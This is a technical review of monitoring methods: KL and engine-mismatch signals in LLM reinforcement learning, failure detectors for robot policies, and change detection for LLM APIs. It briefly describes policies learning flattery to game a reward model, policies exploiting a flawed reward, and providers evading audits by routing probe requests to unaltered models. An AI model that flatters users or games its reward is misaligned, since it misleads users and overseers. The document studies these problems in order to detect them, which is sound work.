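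Some engineers replace the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained every hundred steps or so. The KL then measures only recent change, which hides slow drift just as a rolling window does. A strong penalty also makes the KL less informative, because the KL levels off once any further gain in reward would be smaller than the added penalty. A flat KL therefore shows that reward and penalty are in balance, but it doesn't measure whether the answers are good.

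### Flattery and lost diversity

A model can learn undesirable behavior while staying close to the reference model. Wang and colleagues list flattery, wordiness, and formatting tricks as surface features that reward models tend to score highly and that a policy can learn more easily than better reasoning.

Suppose the reference model agrees with a user's mistaken claim 20% of the time, and the reward model gives agreement an extra 0.3 points. With β = 0.1, the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.3/0.1), or about 20, so the trained model agrees 83% of the time. On these prompts, this raises the average reward by 0.19 points, while the KL of 0.93 nats per answer incurs a penalty of 0.09. If one prompt in 20 contains a mistaken claim, the change adds less than 0.05 nats to the KL averaged over all prompts. That would be easy to miss, since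 the small model that learned to write positive film reviews moved 6.76 nats from its original.

KL in this direction is also a poor measure of diversity, because it rises only slightly when the policy drops answers. Suppose a policy keeps only a set of answers that had a tenth of the reference model's total probability, and their relative probabilities don't change. Its KL is log 10, or about 2.3 nats, which is less than 0.005 nats per token over a 500-token answer.

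Diversity can collapse while the KL stays the same. Suppose the reference model gives one answer to a prompt 25% of the time and 75 other answers 1% of the time each. Early in training, the policy gives 25 of the rarer answers equally often. The probability of each has risen from 1% to 4%, so the KL is log 4, or 1.39 nats. Later, the policy always gives the common answer, whose probability has risen from 25% to 100%. The KL is log 4 again, but the number of different answers has fallen from 25 to one.

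It is unclear how often this happens in real training. In the collapses that Verma describes, the KL usually spikes as the policy's entropy, the randomness of its choices, runs out. Other summary figures can miss a loss of diversity. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, cites a study of AI agents in production whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of their outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Logging entropy takes little compute, and so does counting distinct answers, because a training step often samples 8 or 16 answers to each prompt anyway.

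The code that handles the KL term can also be wrong. Bajaj describes a bug in TRL, a widely used training library. One line in a correction to the KL term replaced each token's probability ratio with an average over the whole answer. The training loss fell as usual, and a contributor found the error only by comparing the code with the published specification.

### Why two programs disagree about the same model

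Most training systems use two programs, called engines. An inference engine such as vLLM generates answers quickly. A training engine such as FSDP or Megatron computes the updates, and the inference engine then receives the new weights. Both engines should run the same policy, but they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token after the same text. This difference is called training–inference mismatch.

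The basic cause is rounding. The 16-bit number format bfloat16, common in training, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. A program that adds 1 to 256 twice, rounding each time, gets 256, but if it adds the two 1s together first, it gets 258. The engines order their sums differently, and a single engine may change its order when the batch size changes.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks called experts, can magnify these differences. When two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding error can change which one the model uses, and this affects every later layer. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that rounding error explained most of the disagreement they measured. Their mixture-of-experts model also had rare but very large disagreements, which grew worse as the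 engines chose different experts in more layers.

The normal KL also depends on numerical precision. Zhang tested 8-bit training on a mixture-of-experts model. From the first step, the KL between the two engines was twice as high when they rounded the weights differently as when they rounded them the same way. Engines that both used 16-bit numbers were 2.5 to 10 times more consistent than the 8-bit engines with shared rounding. A KL that is normal in one system may therefore indicate a fault in another, so the baseline has to come from the same software and number format.

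The usual measures of mismatch also depend on how certain the model is. Let p be the probability the training engine gives a token, k the ratio of this to the inference engine's probability, and ε the difference between the two in log-odds. Yu and colleagues show that

k − 1 = (1 − p) × (e^ε − 1).

With ε = 1, the ratio is 1.02 for a token with p = 0.99 and 2.55 for one with p = 0.1. The measured distribution of ε was almost the same for confident and uncertain tokens. The ratios can therefore rise because the model has become less certain, or fall as its entropy collapses, even if the engines match as closely as before.

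### What the averages hide

The training library verl logs several measures of the gap between the inference and training engines' token probabilities, and researchers have added others. The table shows their values for a 1,000-token answer in which the two engines assign the same probability to every token but one. The inference engine gave that token a probability of 0.40, and the training engine gave it 0.01.

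| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KL between engines | mean of log(inference probability/training probability) | 0.0037 nats |
| Perplexity gap | size of the difference in mean log-probability for each answer | 0.0037 nats |
| Mean probability gap | mean absolute difference in probability | 0.0004 |
| χ² | mean of k², minus 1 | −0.001 |
| Spread of ratios | standard deviation of k | 0.031 |
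| Largest probability gap | maximum absolute difference | 0.39 |

The bad token is obvious only in the last line. The χ² estimate falls slightly, because it rises with tokens that are more likely under the training engine, and this one is less likely.

These probabilities come from *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report by Meituan's LongCat team on a model for text, images and sound. When the team trained it to answer questions about images, collapse often began with a severe mismatch in a few tokens of an answer, or even a single one. The average gap on the other tokens was about 0.001, so one bad token in 1,000 would raise the mean only from 0.0010 to 0.0014. Text written after a bad token also becomes unreliable. When such answers entered the training data, the updates made unlikely tokens more likely, which produced more garbled text.

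The team counted the answers in each batch that had at least one token with a gap above 0.4. The count rose with entropy and gradient size, and the reward eventually fell. The report doesn't give a lead time. Some corrections applied to whole answers failed because the many normal tokens diluted the bad one. Discarding data based on each token's own gap kept the noise out of training.

A monitor should therefore track the number of large gaps as well as the average gap. The largest gap alone is a poor alarm, because a batch contains so many tokens that at least one gap is nearly always large. A better alarm would compare the number of large gaps with the number early in the same run.

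Zhang uses a much cruder rule, which stops training if the KL between engines exceeds 1.0. The KL would reach that threshold only if more than a quarter of all tokens diverged as much as the one in the table. The rule can reasonably guard against broken software, such as a failed transfer of weights, but it would stop training too late to prevent the failure that the LongCat team describes. Zhang's runs lasted at most 60 steps, which is too short to test whether the KL predicts collapse.

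### Does the gap grow before accuracy falls?

Divergence gave no early warning in one well-documented collapse. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters, on about 13,000 maths problems. The perplexity gap between the engines began to widen and accuracy on the validation problems collapsed at around the same point, step 300, so an alarm on the gap would have confirmed the failure too late to prevent it.

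The average answer length changed much earlier, jumping at around step 100 from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000, both in this model and in one twice its size. Zhang and colleagues give a reason why length might matter. Under mild assumptions, the gradient error caused by mismatch is at most a constant times the square of the length, so tripling the length multiplies this limit by nine.

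They used the jump in length to decide when to start lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The reductions began at step 204 in the smaller model and 160 in the larger one, and both runs remained stable. Length is therefore the more promising of the two warnings, giving about 200 steps of notice in the smaller model. But the evidence comes from two closely related models, and the rule for timing the reductions was based on the same experiments. A jump in length can also be a false alarm, because answers may grow longer when a model is learning to reason in more detail.

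*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides a stronger test of the effects of mismatch. It introduces VeXact, an inference engine that reproduces the training engine's probabilities bit for bit, and compares the same training run with VeXact and with vLLM.

The first comparison used REINFORCE, a simple method that makes one update per batch, on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. With vLLM, results improved at first but worsened after step 280. The training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and the score on AIME 2024, an American maths competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score reached 0.534.

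The second comparison used GRPO, a method that makes several updates per batch, on a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters. GRPO requires the probability the model gave each token when generating it. With vLLM, the researchers either recomputed this probability with the training engine or used the inference engine's own record. When they recomputed it, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero by step 1,665. The reward fell to about 0.4 with the recorded values and stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. Further runs with other random seeds and a Llama model supported the same conclusion.

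The researchers also tracked the KL divergence between the current policy and the policy that generated the batch, using both the plain log-ratio and the less noisy k3 estimator. In the run with recomputation, both estimates stayed close to those from the healthy VeXact run for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. The large spike in the gradients also came after this decline began.

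The paper concludes that KL estimates are not sufficient indicators of failed training, but this result is narrow because, with recomputation, both probabilities in the ratio come from the training engine. The KL then measures how far the latest updates have moved the policy and leaves out the disagreement between the training and inference engines. Both estimates rose noticeably when they used the inference engine's recorded probabilities, which include that disagreement. To interpret a flat KL curve, an engineer therefore needs to know which two sets of probabilities it compares.

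### Causes and indicators

Mismatch was a cause of collapse in the VeXact comparison, because removing it by replacing the engine kept training stable. To be a good indicator, it would also have to change before collapse in runs that will fail and seldom change in runs that won't. The collapse at step 300 suggests that mismatch can be a late indicator.

A small mismatch can do damage because its errors do not cancel out. With recomputation, the mismatch shifted updates in different directions for tokens from good and bad answers, and these biases could build up while the KL stayed flat. With the recorded probabilities, some token probabilities in the inference engine moved in the wrong direction after an update, for example falling when the answer had been better than average. This happened to 17.3% of them in the first ten steps of a separate test on school-level maths, but to none with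 VeXact.

Training also causes some of the mismatch. When Zhang and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth of its usual value, the mismatch stayed small, even though the two engines hadn't changed. They conclude that mismatch is an optimisation problem and suspect that large, noisy updates push the weights into regions where rounding errors matter more. This fits the VeXact result, because if mismatch and large updates reinforce each other, removing either one can stop the collapse.

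Dong and colleagues propose a mechanism for this. If X is a token's contribution to the training objective, mismatch adds an unintended term of roughly

Σ Cov(X, 1/k),

summed over the tokens. Suppose the tokens that earn credit also tend to be those to which the inference engine gives too much probability. Training then strengthens this association as if it were part of the task, and the gap grows.

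They tested the idea on the same 30-billion-parameter model that the VeXact researchers used. In one run, they weighted each token's update by the ratio k, up to a fixed limit. This correction, called truncated importance sampling, changes the objective but not the arithmetic of either engine. The gap still grew, but more slowly, as the theory predicts. The gap grew faster with stricter limits on how much individual tokens could influence an update, a common way to stabilise training. It did not grow unusually with a method that applies such limits to whole answers. These comparisons support the mechanism but do not prove it, because each method also changes other aspects of training.

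Results with such corrections are mixed. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, capping the ratios token by token prevented collapse, while most other versions delayed the collapse but made it more complete. In the *LongCat-Next* runs, the same token-level correction delayed failure by only a few steps. In the VeXact experiments, capping the ratios and rejecting answers with a large total mismatch nearly matched the exact engine's results. A correction can also make the logged gap less harmful without shrinking it, so an alarm threshold from uncorrected runs may not suit corrected ones.

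Training can still fail in other ways when both engines agree perfectly, for example if the policy exploits a flawed reward.

### Do dashboards warn 30 to 100 steps ahead?

Verma makes the most specific claim about lead time, saying that most failed runs show signs of trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. The signs are falling entropy, rewards that barely differ between answers to the same prompt, spikes in the gradients and in KL divergence from the reference model, and more badly formatted outputs. Verma considers entropy the most predictive and suggests intervening if it stays below 0.10 for about ten steps.

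The chapter that makes the claim cites no runs to support the interval and doesn't report how many alarms occurred in healthy runs. One case elsewhere in the book fits the claim well. While a model with 14 billion parameters was learning to fix software bugs, its entropy per token fell from 0.42 to 0.03 within 30 steps. According to Verma, the drop was visible 30 steps before the reward made the failure obvious. In an earlier run, a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and its learning stalled, but the run didn't crash, so there is no clear point of failure for measuring how early the warning came.

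The book also reports that reward trails the model's real ability by about 50 to 100 steps. This lag weakens the claim, because an alarm 30 to 100 steps before the reward breaks may come after ability has begun to decline. In one of Verma's runs, the reward held at about 0.50 while accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma advises basing decisions on held-out accuracy, and lead time should be measured against it too.

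Looking back from failures also makes warnings seem more reliable than they are. Suppose a noisy signal crosses its threshold by chance once every 50 steps on average. The probability that it does so at least once between 100 and 30 steps before any given moment is

1 − e^(−70/50) ≈ 75%.

An engineer who searched the logs of failed runs would find an apparent warning in three out of four, even if the signal had nothing to do with the failures. With five signals to search, the engineer would find an apparent warning in almost every failed run.

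Measuring how often the same alarms go off falsely requires healthy runs. If 20 of 100 runs fail, and an alarm goes off in 18 of the failed runs and 24 of the 80 healthy ones, more than half of its alarms are false. The number of steps is also hard to interpret without the batch size. The GRPO runs with VeXact used batches of 64, while Dong and colleagues generated 2,048 answers per step and made four updates from them.

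Verma recognises that low entropy can be a false alarm. In some runs, it meant that the model was settling on good answers, and an automatic stop based on entropy alone would have ended runs that were working. The book therefore recommends only a warning when entropy is low, and stopping training only if rewards also barely differ between answers and held-out accuracy has stopped improving. This should prevent many needless stops, but waiting for accuracy to stall loses much of the lead time that made entropy attractive.

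## Can a robot's changing plans predict failure?

A robot arm may collide with something only seconds after the first sign of trouble, so its monitor needs an immediately available baseline. Many learned robot policies plan several actions ahead and replan before finishing them, so the previous plan can serve as that baseline.

These policies learn by imitating human demonstrations. A policy uses the latest camera image and the position of the arm to generate a short sequence of future actions, called an action chunk. A typical chunk covers 16 time steps. The robot carries out the first four actions and drops the other twelve, and the policy generates a new chunk. Steps 5 to 16 of the old chunk cover the same moments as steps 1 to 12 of the new one, so an engineer can compare them without labels or a second policy.

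*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect a robot's successive plans to disagree before or during a failure. A plan for the next three seconds depends on an implicit prediction of what the robot's actions will do. That prediction is usually right in familiar situations, so the next plan continues the last one, but in unfamiliar situations the robot ends up somewhere the old plan did not allow for, and the new plan has to differ.

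### Adding up the disagreement

Comparing one old plan with one new plan can mislead, because a policy may have several good options. If it passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, two plans drawn from exactly the same policy will disagree in half of all cases. The method that Agia and colleagues propose, STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), therefore compares distributions:

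1. Each time the policy replans, sample many plans from it. Agia and colleagues used 32 or 256, depending on the task.
2. Measure the distance between the overlapping parts of the old and new samples, for example with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the kernel-based distance.
3. Add the distance to a running total for the task.
4. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold set from the final totals of successful runs.

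The running total can reveal a slight jitter that lasts throughout a run, even if no single distance is unusual. Squared MMD is never negative, so the total is highest at the end of the run. A conformal threshold on final totals therefore covers the whole run.

Suppose an arm has to reach past a cup, and its plans differ only in whether they go left or right. If the two routes are far enough apart that their kernel similarity is effectively zero, squared MMD is 2(p − q)², where p and q are the shares of old and new plans that go left. The threshold is 0.60, the highest final total in 19 successful runs.

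| Run | Share of plans going left, at six successive replans | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Settles on the left | 50%, 60%, 90%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 0.02, 0.20, 0.22, 0.22, 0.22 |
| Keeps wavering | 50%, 80%, 30%, 90%, 20%, 70% | 0.18, 0.68, 1.40, 2.38, 2.88 |
| Goes left towards the wrong shelf | 100% throughout | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The wavering run crosses the threshold at the second comparison. With five steps a second and a new plan every four steps, that is 1.6 seconds after the first plan. The run that heads for the wrong shelf never triggers an alarm.

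The score also rises when a policy settles on a side. If the first run had gone from 50% to 100% in one step, that step alone would have added 0.50 and nearly used up the allowance. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) criticizes STAC for this tendency to give high scores when a policy chooses between valid options. The paper's method, FIPER, predicts failure only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its actions are also unusually uncertain.

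### How early are the warnings?

The fullest test of STAC uses a simulated task, Close Box, in which two mobile arms have 24 seconds to fold down three lids. Agia and colleagues set its detection threshold using 50 successful runs. They also tried boxes of unfamiliar sizes, which lowered the policy's success rate from 91% to 41%. STAC detected 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs.

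Detectors that measure how unfamiliar a scene looks did much worse. With the resized boxes, three of them raised an alarm in every successful run, while STAC did so in 7%. This is the best argument here for monitoring actions, since a policy often succeeds in unfamiliar scenes. But a method that checks whether the policy could have generated its new plan from its previous observations was nearly as accurate as STAC (95% against 96%). STAC's advantage was clearer in PushT, a task in which a robot can push a T-shaped block into place in many ways. It was the only method there with a balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm) above 90%.

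How often the policy replans also affects detection. In PushT, STAC detected 95% of failures when the policy replanned every eight steps, 78% when it replanned every four and 61% when it replanned every two. Little changes in two steps, so even a failing policy's successive plans look alike.

In Close Box, the average alarm came 7.2 seconds into failed runs with ordinary boxes and 14.7 seconds into those with resized ones. These times don't show how far ahead of a failure the alarm came, because nobody recorded when each run went wrong. A run counts as failed if the lids are still open after 24 seconds. An alarm at 14.7 seconds comes about nine seconds before that cutoff, but the arm may already have hit the box. Agia (2026), who restates the method in the doctoral thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, says that it detects failures as they occur and does not aim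 to predict them.

Speed alone is again a poor guide to how good a detector is. The fastest detector in the resized-box test took 1.6 seconds, but it was one of the three that flagged every successful run. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) warns about this pattern.

A robot can stop once it has finished its task, while a failing one continues until the time limit, so any running total has longer to grow in failed runs. *EgoOddball* (2026), an audit of early-warning claims in robotics, cites a study in which counting action chunks alone separated failures from successes perfectly. This effect may explain some of STAC's detections, but probably not most of them, because Agia and colleagues summed the scores of every rival method in the same way, and one based on how widely the sampled plans vary detected only 26% of failures.

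### When the robot is consistently wrong

In another simulated task, Cover Object, two robot arms drape a cloth over a box. When the box is further away than in the demonstrations, the policy tends to release the cloth too soon. It does so smoothly, with each plan continuing the last, and STAC detected 12% of these failures. A robot's plans can also be this consistent when it stalls.

For such cases, Agia and colleagues added a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to check the robot's progress. The model receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. It generates questions about what has moved, answers them, and predicts whether the robot will still finish. The combined monitor, Sentinel, raises an alarm if either STAC or the video check does. The table gives the share of failures detected and, in brackets, the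 share of successful runs that raised false alarms.

| Task | STAC | Video check | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close Box, mostly erratic failures | 99% (6%) | 77% (9%) | 100% (13%) |
| Close Box, mostly steady failures | 65% (3%) | 88% (11%) | 96% (14%) |
| Cover Object | 12% (7%) | 85% (7%) | 88% (11%) |
| Push Chair, real robot | 80% (10%) | 90% (0%) | 100% (10%) |

The two checks complement each other, though the Push Chair figures rest on only ten failures and ten successes. Using both checks together also produces more false alarms.

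The video check's performance also depended on the model. GPT-4o worked well on Close Box but wrongly flagged 95% of successful runs in Cover Object. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on Cover Object, but it needed a majority vote over three prompts to reach the figures in the table. GPT-4o flagged every successful run in Close Box when given a single image instead of a video, because it could not tell whether the lids had moved. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones should interpret the videos better.

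Progress checks inherently detect failures late. They raised the alarm about 21 seconds into the 24-second Close Box task and 12 seconds into the 13-second Cover Object task. Agia and colleagues ran the detectors on recordings, so these times apparently exclude the wait for an answer, which averaged 14 seconds for GPT-4o. On tasks this short, the check mostly confirms a failure, but it could save time on a task that lasts several minutes.

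Plans can also disagree when the robot is working well. If someone moves the box, a good policy should change its plan. Some newer control schemes keep each plan close to the previous one, which somewhat slows the robot's reactions, a trade-off that *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) describes. Under such a scheme, agreement between plans is weaker evidence that the robot is working well.

### Two signals from a single plan

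A robot may not have enough computing power to sample hundreds of plans at every step. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only the one plan that the policy already generates. Its first signal is the mean squared difference between the old and new plans where they overlap. The second is the size of the new plan (the square root of the sum of its squared actions), which tends to be large when the robot makes abrupt corrections. A small neural network takes about three milliseconds to estimate the probability of failure from the time elapsed, a description of the task and the history of both signals.

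Huang and colleagues tested ActProbe on four robot policies in simulated kitchens and tabletop tasks. Using only the first quarter of each run, ActProbe averaged an AUROC of 76% over the seven tests that included a one-plan version of STAC, which averaged 69%. On tasks absent from the training data, ActProbe also beat SAFE-MLP, a detector that uses the policy's internal features, by nine points.

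The comparison does not show that ActProbe beats the full STAC method. A separate test did include an MMD score from repeated sampling, which reached 52 to 57%, against 70 to 72% for ActProbe. But STAC needs only successes, while ActProbe learns from labelled failures, which an engineer with a new robot may not have or may not want to cause.

Elapsed time could also inflate these scores. ActProbe receives it as an input, and if successful runs stop early, the first quarter of a failed run lasts longer than the first quarter of a successful one. AUROC on unfamiliar tasks rose to between 88 and 99% over whole runs, but much of that rise may be because failed runs last longer.

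The raw difference between plans also does not account for speed. A difference of one centimetre matters more when a gripper is closing on a handle than when it is crossing the table. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) therefore divides the difference by the robot's average speed, and sets a minimum speed so that the score does not become very large when the arm is almost still.

### Using the score to call for help

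An alarm is more useful if something can still be done. *EVE* (Ali, Patlin and colleagues, 2025) uses STAC's cumulative MMD score to decide when a robot should query a vision-language model. When the score crosses a threshold, the system prompts the model to choose among five of the policy's own candidate paths, drawn on the camera image, and separately prompts it for a simple correction such as "nudge left". The system then steers the policy's next plan towards the combined advice.

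In one run, a robot kept pulling a drawer only partly open. After the score jumped, the robot followed the model's suggestion to move left towards the handle, opened the drawer and put the apple inside. Over seven simulated tasks, the system raised the average success rate from 67.1% to 72.2%. On six mobile tasks, the change in success rate ranged from a loss of 0.4 percentage points to a gain of 2.2, and interventions caused some runs to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

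Using the score to decide when to consult a model saves a lot of time. Each consultation with the largest model took almost 12 seconds, yet an average run was slightly shorter than with RoboMonkey, a rival method that checks every step at about one second each. In Ali and colleagues' plots for the mobile tasks, failed runs score higher than successful ones. Their experiments vary the advice and the steering but do not compare this trigger with alternatives such as intervening at random moments. The higher success rate is therefore evidence that warnings can come early enough to act on, but it does not show that interventions triggered by the score come at the best moments.

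### Does the threshold survive a new task?

The conformal guarantee covers only successful runs like those used for calibration. Agia and colleagues removed successful runs with jittery or damaging behaviour from the calibration set by hand, so the guarantee doesn't cover such runs. When they tried to save effort by calibrating on human demonstrations instead, false alarms rose sharply because the policy's successful runs differ from the demonstrations.

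Small calibration sets weaken the guarantee further. The real robot's set contained ten successful runs, which can support a false-alarm limit no lower than one in 11, or about 9%.

The guarantee no longer holds if the setting changes, though the threshold may still work. With the resized boxes, STAC's false alarm rate stayed at 7% with MMD but rose from 10% to 15% with one of the KL versions. Running totals are especially sensitive to changes in speed. If a normal run has 20 replans that each add 0.02, its total is 0.40. If a heavier object slows the robot and the run takes 35 replans, the total is 0.70, above the example's threshold of 0.60, even if every plan is as consistent as before. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that hardware wear and sensor drift can also invalidate a threshold, and recommends recalibrating in long deployments.

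Setting thresholds for new tasks is even harder. *SAFE* (2025), which introduced the detectors that use internal features, sets thresholds on some tasks and applies them to others, and acknowledges that the false alarm rate may then differ from the target. Suitable thresholds can vary widely between tasks, even for the same robot. Ali and colleagues used 0.48 for placing objects and 0.70 for picking them up. They chose the thresholds for their two-armed robot by searching over a range of values, which doesn't guarantee any particular false alarm rate.

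In the most demanding transfer, Huang and colleagues calibrated ActProbe entirely in simulation, then tried it on a real humanoid robot doing two new tasks, picking up a pear and picking up a milk carton. It was right in 11 of 24 trials, meaning that it raised an alarm when the robot failed or raised none when the robot succeeded. SAFE-MLP was right in five and the one-plan version of STAC in one. The better of two fixed rules, always raising an alarm or never raising one, would have been right in at least 12.

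When ActProbe was used to cut short failing runs while a policy was still learning, the detector was retrained and its threshold reset after every policy update. The policy reached the usual final success rate with about a third of the usual practice, but the detector needed a steady supply of runs with known outcomes.

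## How can changes in deployed language models be detected?

A company that uses a language model through an API can't inspect the weights or the serving software, and the provider may change either without notice. Reading the answers is a slow way to detect a change because they vary even when the model and software stay the same. Researchers have therefore looked for probes that can reveal a change from very few tokens. The first token of an answer is convenient for this because the state before it consists only of the prompt, which can be repeated exactly.

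### Tracking the probabilities of one token

The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends the letter "x" and asks for a single token. Along with the token, the endpoint returns the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Rounding makes these differ slightly between identical requests, because the server's load and hardware vary. The method therefore compares averages:

1. Send the prompt several times in each of two periods. The laboratory tests used ten requests per period.
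2. List every token that appears in any response. If a response leaves one out, fill the gap with the lowest log-probability in that response.
3. Average each token's log-probability within each period, and take the absolute difference between the two averages.
4. Average these differences over all the tokens.
5. Judge the result with a permutation test, shuffling the responses between the two periods.

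Suppose only three tokens appear, and their averages move from −1.20 to −1.25, from −2.10 to −2.00 and from −2.60 to −2.63. The absolute differences are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.03, and their mean is 0.06. If only 1% of the shuffles give a value that large, the endpoint has probably changed.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by fine-tuning them on small numbers of conversations, adding noise to the weights or removing some weights. The method's AUROC was 92%, compared with 88% for a test that asks 100 algebra questions and 67% for one that compares whole answers using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. It reached an AUROC of 90% when about 0.1% of the weights were removed, while about 6% had to be removed for the algebra test to reach that level and half for the MMD test.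 At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a year of hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 with this method, $332 with the algebra test and $146 with the MMD test.

One arbitrary letter works so well as a prompt because most changes to a model alter nearly all its weights, which slightly changes its response to every prompt. Longer prompts raised AUROC by only about one percentage point. All three methods were worse at detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In the smallest model, one step of LoRA changed the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

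### Prompts on the edge between two tokens

Most endpoints don't return log-probabilities. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs only the first token of each answer. The method relies on temperature (T), a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. The model gives every token a score, and if two tokens' scores differ by g, the odds of choosing the higher-scoring one over the other are e^(g/T). When T is near zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score, unless two tokens tie for it.

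A tie makes the choice extremely sensitive to small changes. Suppose two tokens are exactly tied and an update raises the score of one by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its share rises from 50% to 50.25%, and it would take about 300,000 samples to have an 80% chance of detecting that. At a temperature of 0.001, its share rises to more than 99.99%, which a handful of samples can reveal. Chauvin and colleagues derive a general expression for how much each sample reveals. With two tokens, it is

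p(1 − p) × (g/T)²,

where p is the probability of one token and g is now the change in the gap between the scores. For tied tokens p(1 − p) is ¼, so the value grows without limit as the temperature falls. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks so fast that the whole expression approaches zero, and the same prompt reveals almost nothing.

Exact ties should almost never occur, because scores can take any value. In practice, rounding creates many of them, and small variations between requests make the model alternate between the tied tokens even at a temperature of zero. An engineer can find such prompts without any knowledge of the model:

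1. Send many very short random prompts, three times each, at a temperature of zero.
2. Keep up to five prompts that gave more than one answer.
3. Send each of these 50 times to record how often each token appears.
4. At every later check, send each one three times and measure the total variation distance from the record.
5. Average the distances over the prompts.

Using five prompts prevents many false alarms. Even if the model hasn't changed, a prompt with two equally likely next tokens will produce the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. All five prompts will do so only about one time in a thousand.

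In tests on nine open models, the method reached an AUROC of 90% and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. When the change was a single step of fine-tuning, it reached 87%. Comparing whole answers with MMD reached 88% but cost $67 a year. The method can't cover every endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues found tied prompts on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. Two others hid the model's reasoning from the customer, so the first token was not visible. Tied prompts for one model are also almost useless for another, so an engineer has to look for new ones after a real change.

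### Comparing an endpoint with the published model

Both methods compare an endpoint with its own past, so they can't reveal that a provider has served the wrong model from the start. Providers have a motive to do this, because quantisation, which rounds a model's weights more coarsely, makes the model cheaper to run. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead compare the endpoint with a copy of the true model on the tester's own computer, which is possible only when the developer has published the weights.

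The tester sends each of 100 ordinary user requests to the endpoint once and to the local copy 100 times. For every answer, the local copy ranks all possible tokens at each position from most to least likely. The answer's score is the average logarithm of the ranks of its tokens. An answer whose four tokens rank 1, 1, 3 and 1 scores (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0)/4 = 0.27. A high score means that the answer is unlikely according to the local copy.

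Next, the tester finds where the endpoint's answer falls among the 100 local ones. If it scores higher than 80 of them and ties with none, its position is 0.80. Should both models be the same, the positions for the 100 requests will be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they are from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)².

Here n is the number of requests and rᵢ is the i-th smallest position. If every position is about 0.07 too high, ω² is about 0.49, just above 0.46, the value it exceeds by chance 5% of the time.

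Zhu and colleagues also considered providers that send only some requests to an altered model. They varied the share of these requests from none to all and averaged the detection rate over that range. For models with 4-bit weights, the average rate was between 39% and 64%. For 8-bit weights, it was between 5% and 13%, hardly better than the false-alarm rate. Hidden instructions designed to disable a model's safeguards were much easier to detect, with rates of 86% to 90%.

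The test is hard for a provider to recognise because it uses ordinary requests. A provider could easily spot a customer who sends "x" every hour and route those requests to an unaltered model. However, Zhu and colleagues have not tested their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

| | Log-probability tracking | Tied prompts | Rank-based test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester must see | Log-probabilities of the first token | First token at temperature zero | Answers of up to 30 tokens, and the true model's weights |
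| Baseline | Same endpoint, earlier | Same endpoint, earlier | Published model |
| Requests per check | 1, averaged over a day in live use | 15 | 100 |
| Cost of hourly checks for a year | $0.14 | $2.20 | More than $300, plus local computing |
| Smallest change detected | One step of fine-tuning | One step of fine-tuning | One pass of fine-tuning over 500 examples; 4-bit weights some of the time |

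The last cost assumes GPT-4.1's output price, to match the others. Few testers would run the rank-based test every hour, since it is better suited to checking a provider before signing a contract. The sensitivities are also not directly comparable, because the researchers used different models and fine-tuning settings. But if an engineer has access to log-probabilities and only wants to know whether an endpoint has changed, there is little reason to use anything else.

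### What happened on live endpoints

Log-probability tracking was used to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. The timing of real changes was unknown, so the alarm rule was cautious. Each hour, it compared the latest 24 responses with the previous 24 and counted a change only if the average difference in log-probability was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its mean over the previous 100 checks.

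This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. Providers' rates ranged from 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks to zero on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

In June and July 2025, the researchers asked several providers about suspected changes detected by then. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed or denied a particular change, so all 37 remain unconfirmed. At least one was probably harmless. At the provider Chutes, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

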